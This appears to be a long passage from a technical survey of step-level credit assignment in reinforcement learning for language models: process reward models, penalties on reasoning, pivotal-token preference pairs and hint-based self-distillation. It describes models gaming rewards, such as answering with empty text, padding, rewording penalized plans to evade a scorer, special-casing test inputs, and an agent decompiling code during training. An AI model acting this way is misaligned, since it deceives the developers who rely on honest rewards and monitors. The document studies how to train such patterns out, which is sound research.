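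Taking the minimum delayed the exploitation but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the process rewards rose while accuracy dropped sharply. The model had started to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Although a policy can't raise the minimum by adding steps, it can do so by leaving out every step that might be wrong. Each step is scored without the text that follows it, so the scorer can't detect that a harmless opening is the whole answer.

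The baseline can cause a similar failure. Cheng and colleagues also tried subtracting the average step reward once for every step. Suppose two answers each have a total reward of 0.2, one in 3 steps and the other in 8, and the baseline is 0.05 per step. The shorter answer then gets $+0.05$ and the longer one $-0.20$. The model soon learned to write its whole answer as one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Subtracting the baseline per token avoided this.

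*PRPO* (2026) objects that taking the minimum discards the information in the higher scores. This is a fair objection if the goal is better mathematics, where a good step deserves some credit. When the scores measure an unwanted pattern, the higher scores only show that the other steps are clean. More seriously, PURE also penalizes the clean steps before the worst one, and it penalizes a trace with five bad steps no more than a trace with one.

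### How easily policies exploit the scorers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They used two process reward models, which failed in different ways.

With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the reward was the score it gave the last step. This reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, while accuracy never got past 3–4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had another model reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. That probably understates the exploitation, since the other 57% of the gain didn't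 come with correct answers either.

When the reward was the minimum step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Much the same failure occurred in PURE, but it came sooner here. The policy was weak and the problems were very hard for it, so training had few good solutions to reinforce. A stronger model on easier problems might have taken longer to fail.

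The Qwen scorer had looked robust in an earlier test. Tiwari and colleagues searched for sequences of up to 100 tokens that raise the score of flawed solutions. The best sequence for the small Skywork scorer raised the score on held-out solutions from 0.305 to 0.924, but no sequence worked well on the Qwen scorer. When a solution's score is its lowest step score, inserting text can't hide a bad step, but a policy in training can learn to leave the step out. Developers should therefore test a scorer by training a small policy against it, as well as by scoring fixed text.

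Averaging the scores leaves a milder version of the summation problem. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out what happens when a model adds $m$ restatements with average score $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$ to $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$:

$$\text{change in score}=\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}}-\bar r)$$

In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding five restatements that each score 0.9 raises the average from 0.67 to 0.81. When the team inserted restatements into real solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. The figure was 38.8% for a DeepSeek scorer and 22.4% for Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd was more sensitive to the order of the steps, and its score rose by more than 10% in 32.8% of cases when the team reordered them without breaking the logic.

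Shihab and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed penalty for each step. In the three-step example, one restatement raises the average by 0.058, so a penalty of 0.06 per step outweighs that gain. In a 50-step trace with the same average, a restatement raises the average by only about 0.005, and the same penalty would discourage useful steps as well. The penalty also does not deter reordering.

Rewarding longer reasoning isn't safe either. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) did this, and in some runs the model padded its reasoning with line breaks or repeated the same step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training on process rewards alone led to answers with no real steps under one scorer and a single step under another.

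### Combining process and outcome rewards

The most reliable remedy is to keep an outcome reward that the policy can't easily fake. When Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used process rewards for the rest, the model trained stably and its average score rose to 53.3. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark with 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. But adding answers also helped two other models.

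Even this mixture failed when the team doubled the process rewards. At step 361, some correct answers became long and highly repetitive, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The team then tried giving such answers no reward, but this taught the model to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed, even though the repetition was only padding and concealed nothing.

Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only for groups where the outcome reward gives no signal, typically because every answer is wrong. With this method, process and outcome rewards rose together during training.

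Another option is to phase out the process reward. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers. They had a judge model score every turn and added the normalized scores to the advantage with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5. In one version they kept this weight throughout training, and in another they reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

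| Training | Average score | Rollouts cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept inspecting frames and calling tools, which the judge rewarded, and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. The researchers decided when to reduce the weight based on when this behavior began, so a new project would need its own trial run.

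This schedule doesn't carry over well to removing a pattern. Zhao and colleagues could drop the step scores because the outcome reward also favored good editing. If the outcome reward instead favors gaming a test, training can bring the gaming back once the developer removes the penalty, so the penalty has to stay in place as long as that incentive exists.

### Asking a model about each step of an agent

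In work from November 2026, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, get step scores without training a scorer. Their method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model called Jev 1.13 that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each episode, it receives the task, a log of actions and results, and whether the agent succeeded. For each step it then estimates the probability $p_{i,k}$ that the step made progress. The credit is

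$$c_{i,k}=\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in all attempts at the task. The method adds this credit, times a weight, to the advantage after normalization. Each step gets credit only for its own score, so a good step late in the episode doesn't raise the credit of earlier ones.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

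| Success rate | GRPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

These are large gains, and in ALFWorld they appeared in all three training runs. Much of the benefit probably comes from tasks where all of the agent's early attempts fail. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups in ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 in WebShop, so the agent could learn almost nothing from those groups with GRPO. DM-PRM could still distinguish useful steps in failed attempts, such as opening the fridge, from unhelpful ones, such as walking in circles. Scoring cost less than \$20 per run.

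The agent did much worse when, as a control, the team replaced the judgments with a simple rule. The rule gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which earned a score of 1 but didn't help with the task. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 11.4% of episodes in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM.

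The agent also learned to browse more and buy less when each step's score was compared with the average for all steps. An untrained agent in WebShop usually buys the wrong product, so purchases get low scores and searches get high ones. Suppose searches average 0.6, purchases average 0.2, and all steps together average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting the overall average and dividing by the standard deviation gives a fairly sensible purchase with a score of 0.35 a credit of $-0.2$, while a routine search with a score of 0.6 gets $+0.8$. The team fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. With the same divisor, the credits become $+0.6$ and 0.

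That fix would be a mistake if the pattern being removed were itself one of the kinds. If plans to game a test are compared only with one another, their credits sum to zero, so training would favor the less blatant plans over the more blatant ones without changing the overall frequency of such plans.

DM-PRM is easy to adapt to an unwanted pattern, because only the question given to the judge has to change. But the published tests used a question about progress, in two simple environments and with one small policy. In these tests, the step scores and the outcome reward mostly favored the same behavior. With a question about gaming, the two would conflict, and the policy would have much more to gain from fooling the judge.

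### Penalties on length and language

Developers have used penalties on reasoning for some time to make it shorter or easier to read. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025, compares the length $\ell_i$ of each answer with the shortest and longest answers to the same question:

$$b_i=0.5-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

Right answers get $b_i$ as an additional reward, and wrong answers get it only when it is negative. If answers range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a right answer gets $+0.5$ at 1,000 tokens and $-0.5$ at 5,000. A short wrong answer gets no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for giving up quickly. Moonshot introduced the penalty only after an initial period of training, because it could slow down early learning.

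A length penalty lowers the reward for every token a model writes. If the reward for a right answer is 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a 500-token check lowers the reward by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. The penalty removes padding, but it applies equally to a sentence like "that would be cheating", which may lower the reward even apart from the penalty. A developer who adds a length penalty should check that it doesn't also remove this kind of deliberation.

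A segment penalty is more precise. One could find the first step after which the model can already give the right answer, as Zhai and colleagues did to measure redundancy, and penalize only the steps after it:

$$A_{i,k}=A_i-c\,\mathbb 1\{k>k^\star\}$$

Suppose three quarters of the answers are right, so $A_i$ is $+0.58$ for right answers and $-1.73$ for wrong ones. With $c=0.3$, a padded sentence in a right answer still gets $+0.28$. But if the sentence has no effect on the result, the outcome terms cancel out over many rollouts ($0.75\times0.58-0.25\times1.73\approx0$) and only the penalty remains, so a modest penalty is enough for such patterns. The weak point is $k^\star$, because if the model reached the answer early by a lucky guess, the penalty falls on the reasoning that would have justified it.

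The best-known penalty on how a model reasons is for mixing languages. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages in its chain of thought. For R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, so with English as the target, a chain of thought with 900 English words out of 1,000 received a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek reported that this slightly lowered performance, but kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. In a later test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency deteriorated during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming.

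The language of the reasoning, like its length, is well suited to a penalty because a program can measure it fully from the text. When developers penalize written plans to game a test, they are trying to change something other than the text.

### What a negative update does

That a penalty mostly promotes the next likeliest token follows from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. The log-probability of token $y$ is

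$$\log\pi_y=z_y-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to the logit $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_y}{\partial z_j}=\mathbb 1\{j=y\}-\pi_j$$

A penalty moves the logits the opposite way. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, penalizing the first changes the logits in proportion to $-0.4$, $+0.3$ and $+0.1$. After an update of that size, the probabilities are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, and the second token has gone from 3 times to 3.7 times as likely as the third.

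Suppose the three tokens begin the sentences "I'll special-case the test inputs", "I'll handle the values in the tests separately" and "I'll fix the parser". Penalizing the first mostly raises the probability of the second, which describes the same plan. This is one way models learn to reword penalized content.

It makes a big difference whether the scorer also catches the second sentence. If token $j$ has reward $r_j$ and the average reward is $\bar r$, the average change in its logit over many samples is

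$$\mathbb E[\Delta z_j]=\eta\,\pi_j\,(r_j-\bar r)$$

| Sentence | Probability | Only the first flagged | Both plans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-case the inputs | 0.6 | $-0.24\eta$ | $-0.06\eta$ |
| Handle the values separately | 0.3 | $+0.18\eta$ | $-0.03\eta$ |
| Fix the parser | 0.1 | $+0.06\eta$ | $+0.09\eta$ |

If each flagged sentence gets a reward of $-1$ and the scorer flags both the undesired sentence and its paraphrase, only the honest sentence becomes more likely. A scorer that recognizes paraphrases therefore helps more than a larger penalty. But it also slows training, because the model rarely writes the honest sentence and most of its samples get the same penalty.

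When only one token is flagged, the average push on it is $\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)$ per unit of penalty. This is $0.24\eta$ when the token's probability $\pi$ is 0.6, but only about $0.01\eta$ when it is 0.99, because the model then rarely samples anything else. Penalties are therefore slow to remove a pattern that the model almost always produces. Examples of the desired alternative help more, because they don't depend on the model sampling it by chance.

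### Good tokens in penalized answers

The softmax calculation treats the logits as independent numbers, but a real model computes them all from a shared internal state. Pushing that state away from one token also pushes it away from tokens the model represents similarly. This may usefully lower the probability of a paraphrase, but it can also lower the probability of text the developer wants to keep.

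*Unintentional Unalignment*, a 2024 study of DPO by Razin and colleagues, found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The preferred and rejected refusals were so similar that lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other, which made compliance more likely. Removing the pairs that the model represented most similarly made the drop smaller.

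Deng and colleagues found a related effect in GRPO in 2025. During training, the probability of right answers sometimes barely rose or even fell. They traced this to penalizing every token of a wrong answer equally, even though wrong answers share many steps with right ones. Their remedy, NTHR, uses the right answers in the group to find the tokens whose penalties do the most harm, and weakens those penalties. It consistently improved the mathematics performance of models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

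Long agent runs contain more good steps that can be wrongly penalized. Zhang points out that a single wrong tool call in the third turn can lead to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions after it. Zhao and colleagues used $2\min(n_+,n_-)/(n_++n_-)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of turns rated good and bad, to measure how evenly the two are mixed in a rollout. The value is 0 if all the rated turns are good or all are bad, and 1 if there are equally many of each. It was 0.65 for their longest task, which averaged 87 turns before training, and 0.30 to 0.39 for the three shorter ones. Outcome-only training also helped least on the longest task, where it raised the task score by 0.05, compared with at least 0.15 on each of the others. Four tasks are too few to show that mixing caused the smaller improvement.

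In mathematics, withholding credit from bad steps in right answers seems to matter more than protecting good steps in wrong ones. Ye and colleagues found that filtering only the wrong answers, which spares those with sound reasoning, helped less than filtering only the right ones. This fits the earlier argument that accidental penalties on sound steps cancel out over many rollouts. However, Han and colleagues improved results by sparing such steps, which suggests that the penalties don't cancel out completely.

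A penalty on an unwanted pattern can avoid much of this harm if it covers only the tokens of the flagged step and leaves the rest of the rollout to the outcome reward. It can also skip any opening words that the flagged step shares with acceptable ones. For example, "I'll special-case the test inputs" and "I'll fix the parser" both begin with "I'll", so penalizing that word makes the honest sentence less likely too. The penalty should start at "special-case", the first word that differs.

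## Fine-tuning only on the pivotal steps

A penalty that starts at "special-case" makes that plan less likely, but it doesn't determine what the model writes instead. A developer can also supply the replacement and train on it only at the points where the choice matters. They can pair a good and a bad continuation of the same text, replace the bad step with a corrected one, or, in the newest method, insert a short hint and train the model to behave the same way without it. In nearly all the experiments, the goal was more correct answers, so a developer who uses these methods against an unwanted pattern has to choose the steps differently.

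### Pivotal token search

Microsoft trained phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, partly on preference pairs that differ in a single token. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reason with a correct solution to an algebra problem. The token "negative" raised the chance of a right answer from 42% to 93%, and a later token lowered it from 95% to 71%. Preference optimization on the whole solution would reinforce both tokens, and it would reinforce the harmful one strongly because the model had given it a probability of only 0.12.

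Pivotal token search finds such tokens as follows:

1. Take a question that the model answers correctly 20–80% of the time, and one complete answer to it.
2. Estimate the chance of success before and after a segment of the answer by sampling completions and checking their results. The first segment is the whole answer.
3. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, drop the segment. Otherwise split it where half of its total log-probability lies on each side, and repeat with both halves.
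4. When a segment is down to one token and still changes the chance by at least the threshold (0.2 in the algebra example), keep that token as pivotal.
5. Use the question and all the text before the token as the prompt. The preferred completion is one token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected completion is one that lowers it.

If a 4,000-token answer has one pivotal token, the search needs about 13 estimates instead of 4,000. At 64 completions per estimate, it generates under 2 million tokens instead of about 500 million.

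The search can miss a token when a rise and a fall cancel out within a segment, and this can hide an unwanted pattern. Suppose an agent starts with a 15% chance of gaming the tests. It proposes to special-case the inputs, which raises the chance to 60%, then rejects the idea and works honestly, which lowers it to 0%. The net change is only 15 percentage points, so a search with a threshold of 20 points stops at once and finds neither the plan nor the rejection. Testing every sentence with a few samples first would avoid this.

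Microsoft made about 250,000 pairs this way, over half of them from multiple-choice questions. It then ran a second round of DPO on about 850,000 pairs of whole answers, most of them ranked by GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Whole answers | Pivotal pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 69.8 | 66.5 | 75.4 |
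| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Training on the pivotal pairs improved mathematics performance more than training on the whole answers. But the two datasets also differed in their questions and in which models wrote the answers, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from targeting single tokens.

Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. In one of Microsoft's pairs, the preferred token begins "cross-multiplying" and the rejected one begins "multiplying both sides by". Both are valid, but the model succeeds more often after the first. The search measures only how much a token changes the success rate, not why. With a threshold of 0.2, it could label the earlier sentence about special-casing as *preferred*, because that sentence raised the pass rate by 22.5 points. Here too, the developer has to count gamed runs instead of passed tests.

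### Step-DPO and critical tokens

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) had earlier built pairs from whole steps. They collected wrong solutions, had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step, and sampled new continuations from just before it. When a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the preferred step and the wrong step became the rejected one. In one pair, the shared text reduces a problem to finding the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30 instead of 15. The preferred step divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to get 3.

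Training on about 10,000 pairs raised accuracy on MATH by 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 3.0 points for a 72-billion-parameter model. Corrections sampled from the model itself worked better than corrections by people or GPT-4. The model gives outside text a much lower probability, which Lai and colleagues argue makes the gradient too weak to raise it. In the blackmail experiments, sentences the model had written itself also changed its behavior most.

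In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues object that Step-DPO uses only one step and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They instead score every step with a trained process reward model. This may suit mathematics, but it brings back the risk that the model can earn high scores for the wrong reasons.

The first wrong step may also be the wrong place to train. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, sampled 64 continuations after every token of 200 wrong solutions. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeded and fewer than 5% succeeded from any later point. In 65% of the grade-school solutions and 87% of the competition solutions, the critical token wasn't the one people had marked as the error. For the grade-school problems, it came after the error about as often as before it, so the model could often still have recovered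 from the error. When the researchers banned the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded.

Sampling that much for a whole training set would take too much computation, so they trained one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones. A token is suspect if it has a low probability under the first copy and a high probability under the second. On grade-school problems, this took as little as 0.002% of the computation that sampling required. They then used DPO to penalize the suspect tokens in rejected solutions. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) weights every token by a similar comparison. Its simplest version compares the same model under two different prompts. A developer could try this with one prompt for honest repairs and another for code that merely passes the tests, though Liu and colleagues got their best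 results by training two models.

*GPO* (2025) formally links such pairs to credit assignment. It proves that if the advantage $A$ determines which of two steps is preferred, DPO on single steps has the same optimum as maximizing each step's log-probability weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. Its version of DPO, which focuses on critical steps, beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores by about 1 to 7 points.

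### A pair for an unwanted pattern

Here is what one pair could look like for an agent that repairs code:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Two tests of the date parser fail. Repair the parser. |
| Shared reasoning | "Both failing tests use two-digit years. The parser expects four digits." |
| Rejected step | "I'll special-case the inputs that the tests use." |
| Preferred step | "I'll make the parser accept two-digit years." |

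Both steps begin with "I'll" after the same text, so that word cancels out of the loss and needs no special treatment.

To get the preferred step, the developer samples several alternatives from the model at this point and continues each one many times. A judge that sees only the code edits counts how often each alternative leads to gaming. The developer should choose one with a low gaming rate and confirm that rate with new samples. Choosing by wording could let through the reworded plan, "I'll handle the values in the tests separately". That plan should be the rejected step in a second pair with the same beginning.

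### Replacing the bad step

Training on pairs requires a good alternative to the bad step, and sampling may never produce one. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model writes the alternative itself, given a reference solution. The model compares its failed attempt with the reference, finds the first wrong step and writes one step to replace it, which is easier than solving the problem. The team discarded replacements that gave away the final answer.

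They tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, with 32 new attempts at each:

| Attempts continue from | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the wrong step | 31 | 0.07% |
| A replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.17% |
| A replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

Deleting the incorrect step made almost no difference, presumably because the model then made the same mistake or another one. For problems this hard, identifying the incorrect step helps little without a better step to replace it.

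The team then fine-tuned the model on the text before the error and the replacement, leaving out everything after the replacement. The resulting model solved 202 problems in a set of 235. It solved 162 when they left out the text before the error, and 111 when they kept that text but also trained on the successful continuation. Yang and colleagues suspect that copying complete solutions leaves the model with fewer approaches to explore in the reinforcement learning that follows.

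After that reinforcement learning, the model scored 25.6% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, up from 11.7% before any training. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so the replacements added only 2.1 points. Yang and colleagues report an average of 33.7 with their method and 28.3 with reinforcement learning alone, but both averages include the reward on the training problems. On the four test sets, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0. A model fine-tuned on the reference solutions themselves averaged 21.2 on the test sets after reinforcement learning, below the untrained model's 25.1.

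To train out gaming, the developer would apply this method to gamed runs instead of failed ones and use an honest repair as the reference, which the project's own history often contains. But training on the text before the bad step also reinforces that text. If the agent has written "the tests only check two inputs, which is convenient", fine-tuning will make that remark more likely. The developer should either start the replacement earlier or leave such sentences out of the loss.

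The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a related method for agents. CausalFlow intervenes on steps to find which ones caused a failure, checks the corrections, and turns the wrong and corrected steps into preference pairs.

### Learning to recover

A model will still sometimes begin with unsafe reasoning, so it also helps to train it to correct itself. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bad start makes unsafe answers more likely. When the researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter model the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning about harmful requests, its share of safe final answers fell from 68% to 48%.

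Their method, RECAP, plants such reasoning during reinforcement learning. It pairs harmful requests with reasoning from a model that tends to comply, and harmless requests with reasoning from a model that refuses too much. The policy continues from the planted reasoning, and the reward depends only on its final answer. The update skips the planted text, so training doesn't reinforce it. The team compared RECAP with the same kind of reinforcement learning without planted reasoning, using a model with 8 billion parameters. All figures are averages over three runs.

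| Test | Without planted reasoning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning planted | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 82.2 | 83.6 |

The gain on disguised requests is the most useful result here, because that test contained no planted reasoning. Planting reasoning in half of the safety prompts gave the best balance. When all of them contained it, the model never practiced starting safely by itself, and its safety scores dropped. Planted passages of 500 words worked better than passages of 700. Planting *safe* reasoning was worse than planting none, apparently because the model could earn the reward just by continuing it.

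*Self-ReSET* (2026) argues against using fixed passages from other models, because they cover only a narrow range of the policy's errors, and those errors change during training. In RECAP, passages from two unrelated models worked about equally well, so this may not be a serious problem for safety. But plans to game a test depend much more on the particular task, so a developer would do better to use the policy's own passages.

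*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes its openings from failed attempts, and in one version cuts them so that about half of the continuations succeed. That is a sensible target for GRPO because, in groups of 8 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups would then have identical scores throughout.

RECAP doesn't directly make the unsafe reasoning less likely. A model could keep writing "I could special-case these inputs" and learn only to decide against it. This is a good result if the developer cares about what the model does, and a monitor can still read the deliberation.

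### Hints at the point of error

*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the newest method, which Cursor, the maker of a code editor with a built-in agent, used to train its May 2026 model. The method needs neither a written replacement nor new continuations. In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist during a long run, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning barely discourages it.

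Cursor inserts a short hint just before the bad turn. For example, if the model called an unavailable tool, the hint might list the available ones. With the hint in context, the model gives the unavailable tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. The model with the hint serves as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. A loss applied only to that turn moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Cursor also continues reinforcement learning on the whole run.

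*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes out one version of such a loss. With $s$ for the text so far and $z$ for the hint,

$$q(a)=\pi_{\bar\theta}(a\mid s,z),\qquad p(a)=\pi_\theta(a\mid s),\qquad \ell=\sum_a\min\!\Big(q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)},\;0.05\Big)$$

The bar over $\theta$ means that the teacher's parameters stay fixed during the update. Without the cap of 0.05, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, or forward KL. The cap may stabilize training on long answers, but it would be a mistake at a pivotal step. If a hint raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.7, that word's term is $0.7\ln 7\approx1.36$. A term above the cap has no gradient, so this term wouldn't train the student to make the change that the hint produced.

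According to *Composer Recipe Mapping*, a set of unofficial notes, Cursor's post cites two papers from early 2026. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), where the teacher sees information such as the correct answer and the student sees only the question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* extended the idea to feedback from the environment. "On-policy" means the student learns from text it wrote. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that ordinary distillation takes a lot of compute because a much larger teacher has to process all of that text.

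### What Cursor published

Cursor says it used hints on behaviors ranging from coding style to communication, but it didn't publish a comparison with and without hints, or how often the model called missing tools before and after. It published benchmark results for the finished model, but these can't show what the hints contributed because Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that the detailed training paper covers the previous version.

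Cursor also did not report using hints against reward hacking, although its monitoring agents found cases of it during training. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Composer 2.5 is therefore evidence that a company thought hints were worth using in a large training run, but not that hints remove a pattern that increases reward. Calling a missing tool is an easy case, since the call gains the model nothing.

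### Evidence for and against self-distillation

Other groups have measured the effect of self-distillation directly. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (ICML 2026) trains a model so that its first attempt matches the second attempt it writes after reading a critique. This method beat strong baselines on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. *Search-E1* (2026) alternates self-distillation with GRPO. Its teacher sees only the outline of another attempt's searches, not the answer.

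Reasoning models do worse when the teacher has too much information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites an experiment in which giving the teacher extra information lowered their accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. The review attributes the drop to the kind of information rather than to self-distillation itself. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites two explanations. A teacher that has seen the solution expresses little uncertainty, and the student learns to stop expressing it too. The student also can't see the facts that guided the teacher, so it learns an average of what teachers with different facts would write.

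Both explanations matter for how a hint is worded. "The bug is in line 40" helps on only one task, but "the repair must work for all inputs" applies to every task, and the student can learn to act on it without being given the hint. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) mentions earlier work that used general instructions like this, such as a request to be concise. The loss of expressed doubt is harder to avoid. A model that has just read "don't special-case the tests" has no reason to write "that would be cheating", and training the student to match that model may remove the sentence from the student's output too.

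The clearest negative result comes from agents that repair code. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix code that wouldn't compile. A repair earned 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a judge found it equivalent to a known good repair. The model trained using GRPO with this reward got 48% of repairs fully right. Weighting the updates within each run by a judge's step scores raised this to 53% and cut the average run from 23.5 steps to 17.0.

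The team also tried two forms of self-distillation from a teacher with extra information, and both did worse than stable GRPO. With OPSD, the model's choices became less varied, its gradients grew and its tool use got worse. With π-Distill, the agent kept using tools but tended to finish too early. Li and colleagues think the other tokens diluted the signal from the few important decisions. If a bad turn has 200 tokens in a run of 100,000, a loss that weights tokens equally puts only 0.2% of its weight on that turn.

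Cursor's method avoids that problem by training only on the bad turn, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. But the benefit then depends on finding that turn, and Li and colleagues didn't test hints at selected turns.

### When matching a better teacher makes things worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad showed in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (ICML 2026) that common self-distillation losses can raise the probability of worse actions even when the teacher earns more reward. This holds for the reverse KL, which measures the divergence from student to teacher, and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric mixture. They also prove that forward cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as the forward KL when the teacher is fixed, can improve the policy steadily.

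The three sentences from the previous section illustrate the difference. The student gives "special-case the inputs", "handle the values separately" and "fix the parser" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that a hint against special-casing changes these to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. If we treat each sentence as one token, the forward KL changes each logit in proportion to $q_j-p_j$, and the reverse KL in proportion to

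$$p_j\Big(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

The same calculation works for the other methods. Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because each method has its own step size.

| Training signal | Special-case the inputs | Handle the values separately | Fix the parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the first sentence | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Preference pair, third over first | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
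| Fine-tuning on the third | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| Hint, forward KL | −0.55 | −0.05 | +0.60 |
| Hint, reverse KL | −0.68 | +0.35 | +0.33 |

With the reverse KL, the reworded plan gains slightly more than the honest repair, although the teacher assigns the honest repair almost three times the probability. Enough updates at this one point would eventually make the student's probabilities match the teacher's, but a real run seldom returns to exactly the same text. *Composer Recipe Mapping* gives Cursor's loss as the reverse KL. If that is right, the choice of loss matters most for patterns that are easy to reword.

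The preference pair does not change the reworded plan's logit, so the second pair is needed. Fine-tuning on the honest sentence lowers the logits of both dishonest sentences, and nobody has to list them. In a real model the sentences share internal features, so these figures show only the direct effect.

### Cost and side effects

| Method | Main cost per example | Also needs | Main side effect |
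|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Up to about 2 million sampled tokens with pivotal token search | A reliable check of the outcome | Reworded versions survive unless they have pairs of their own |
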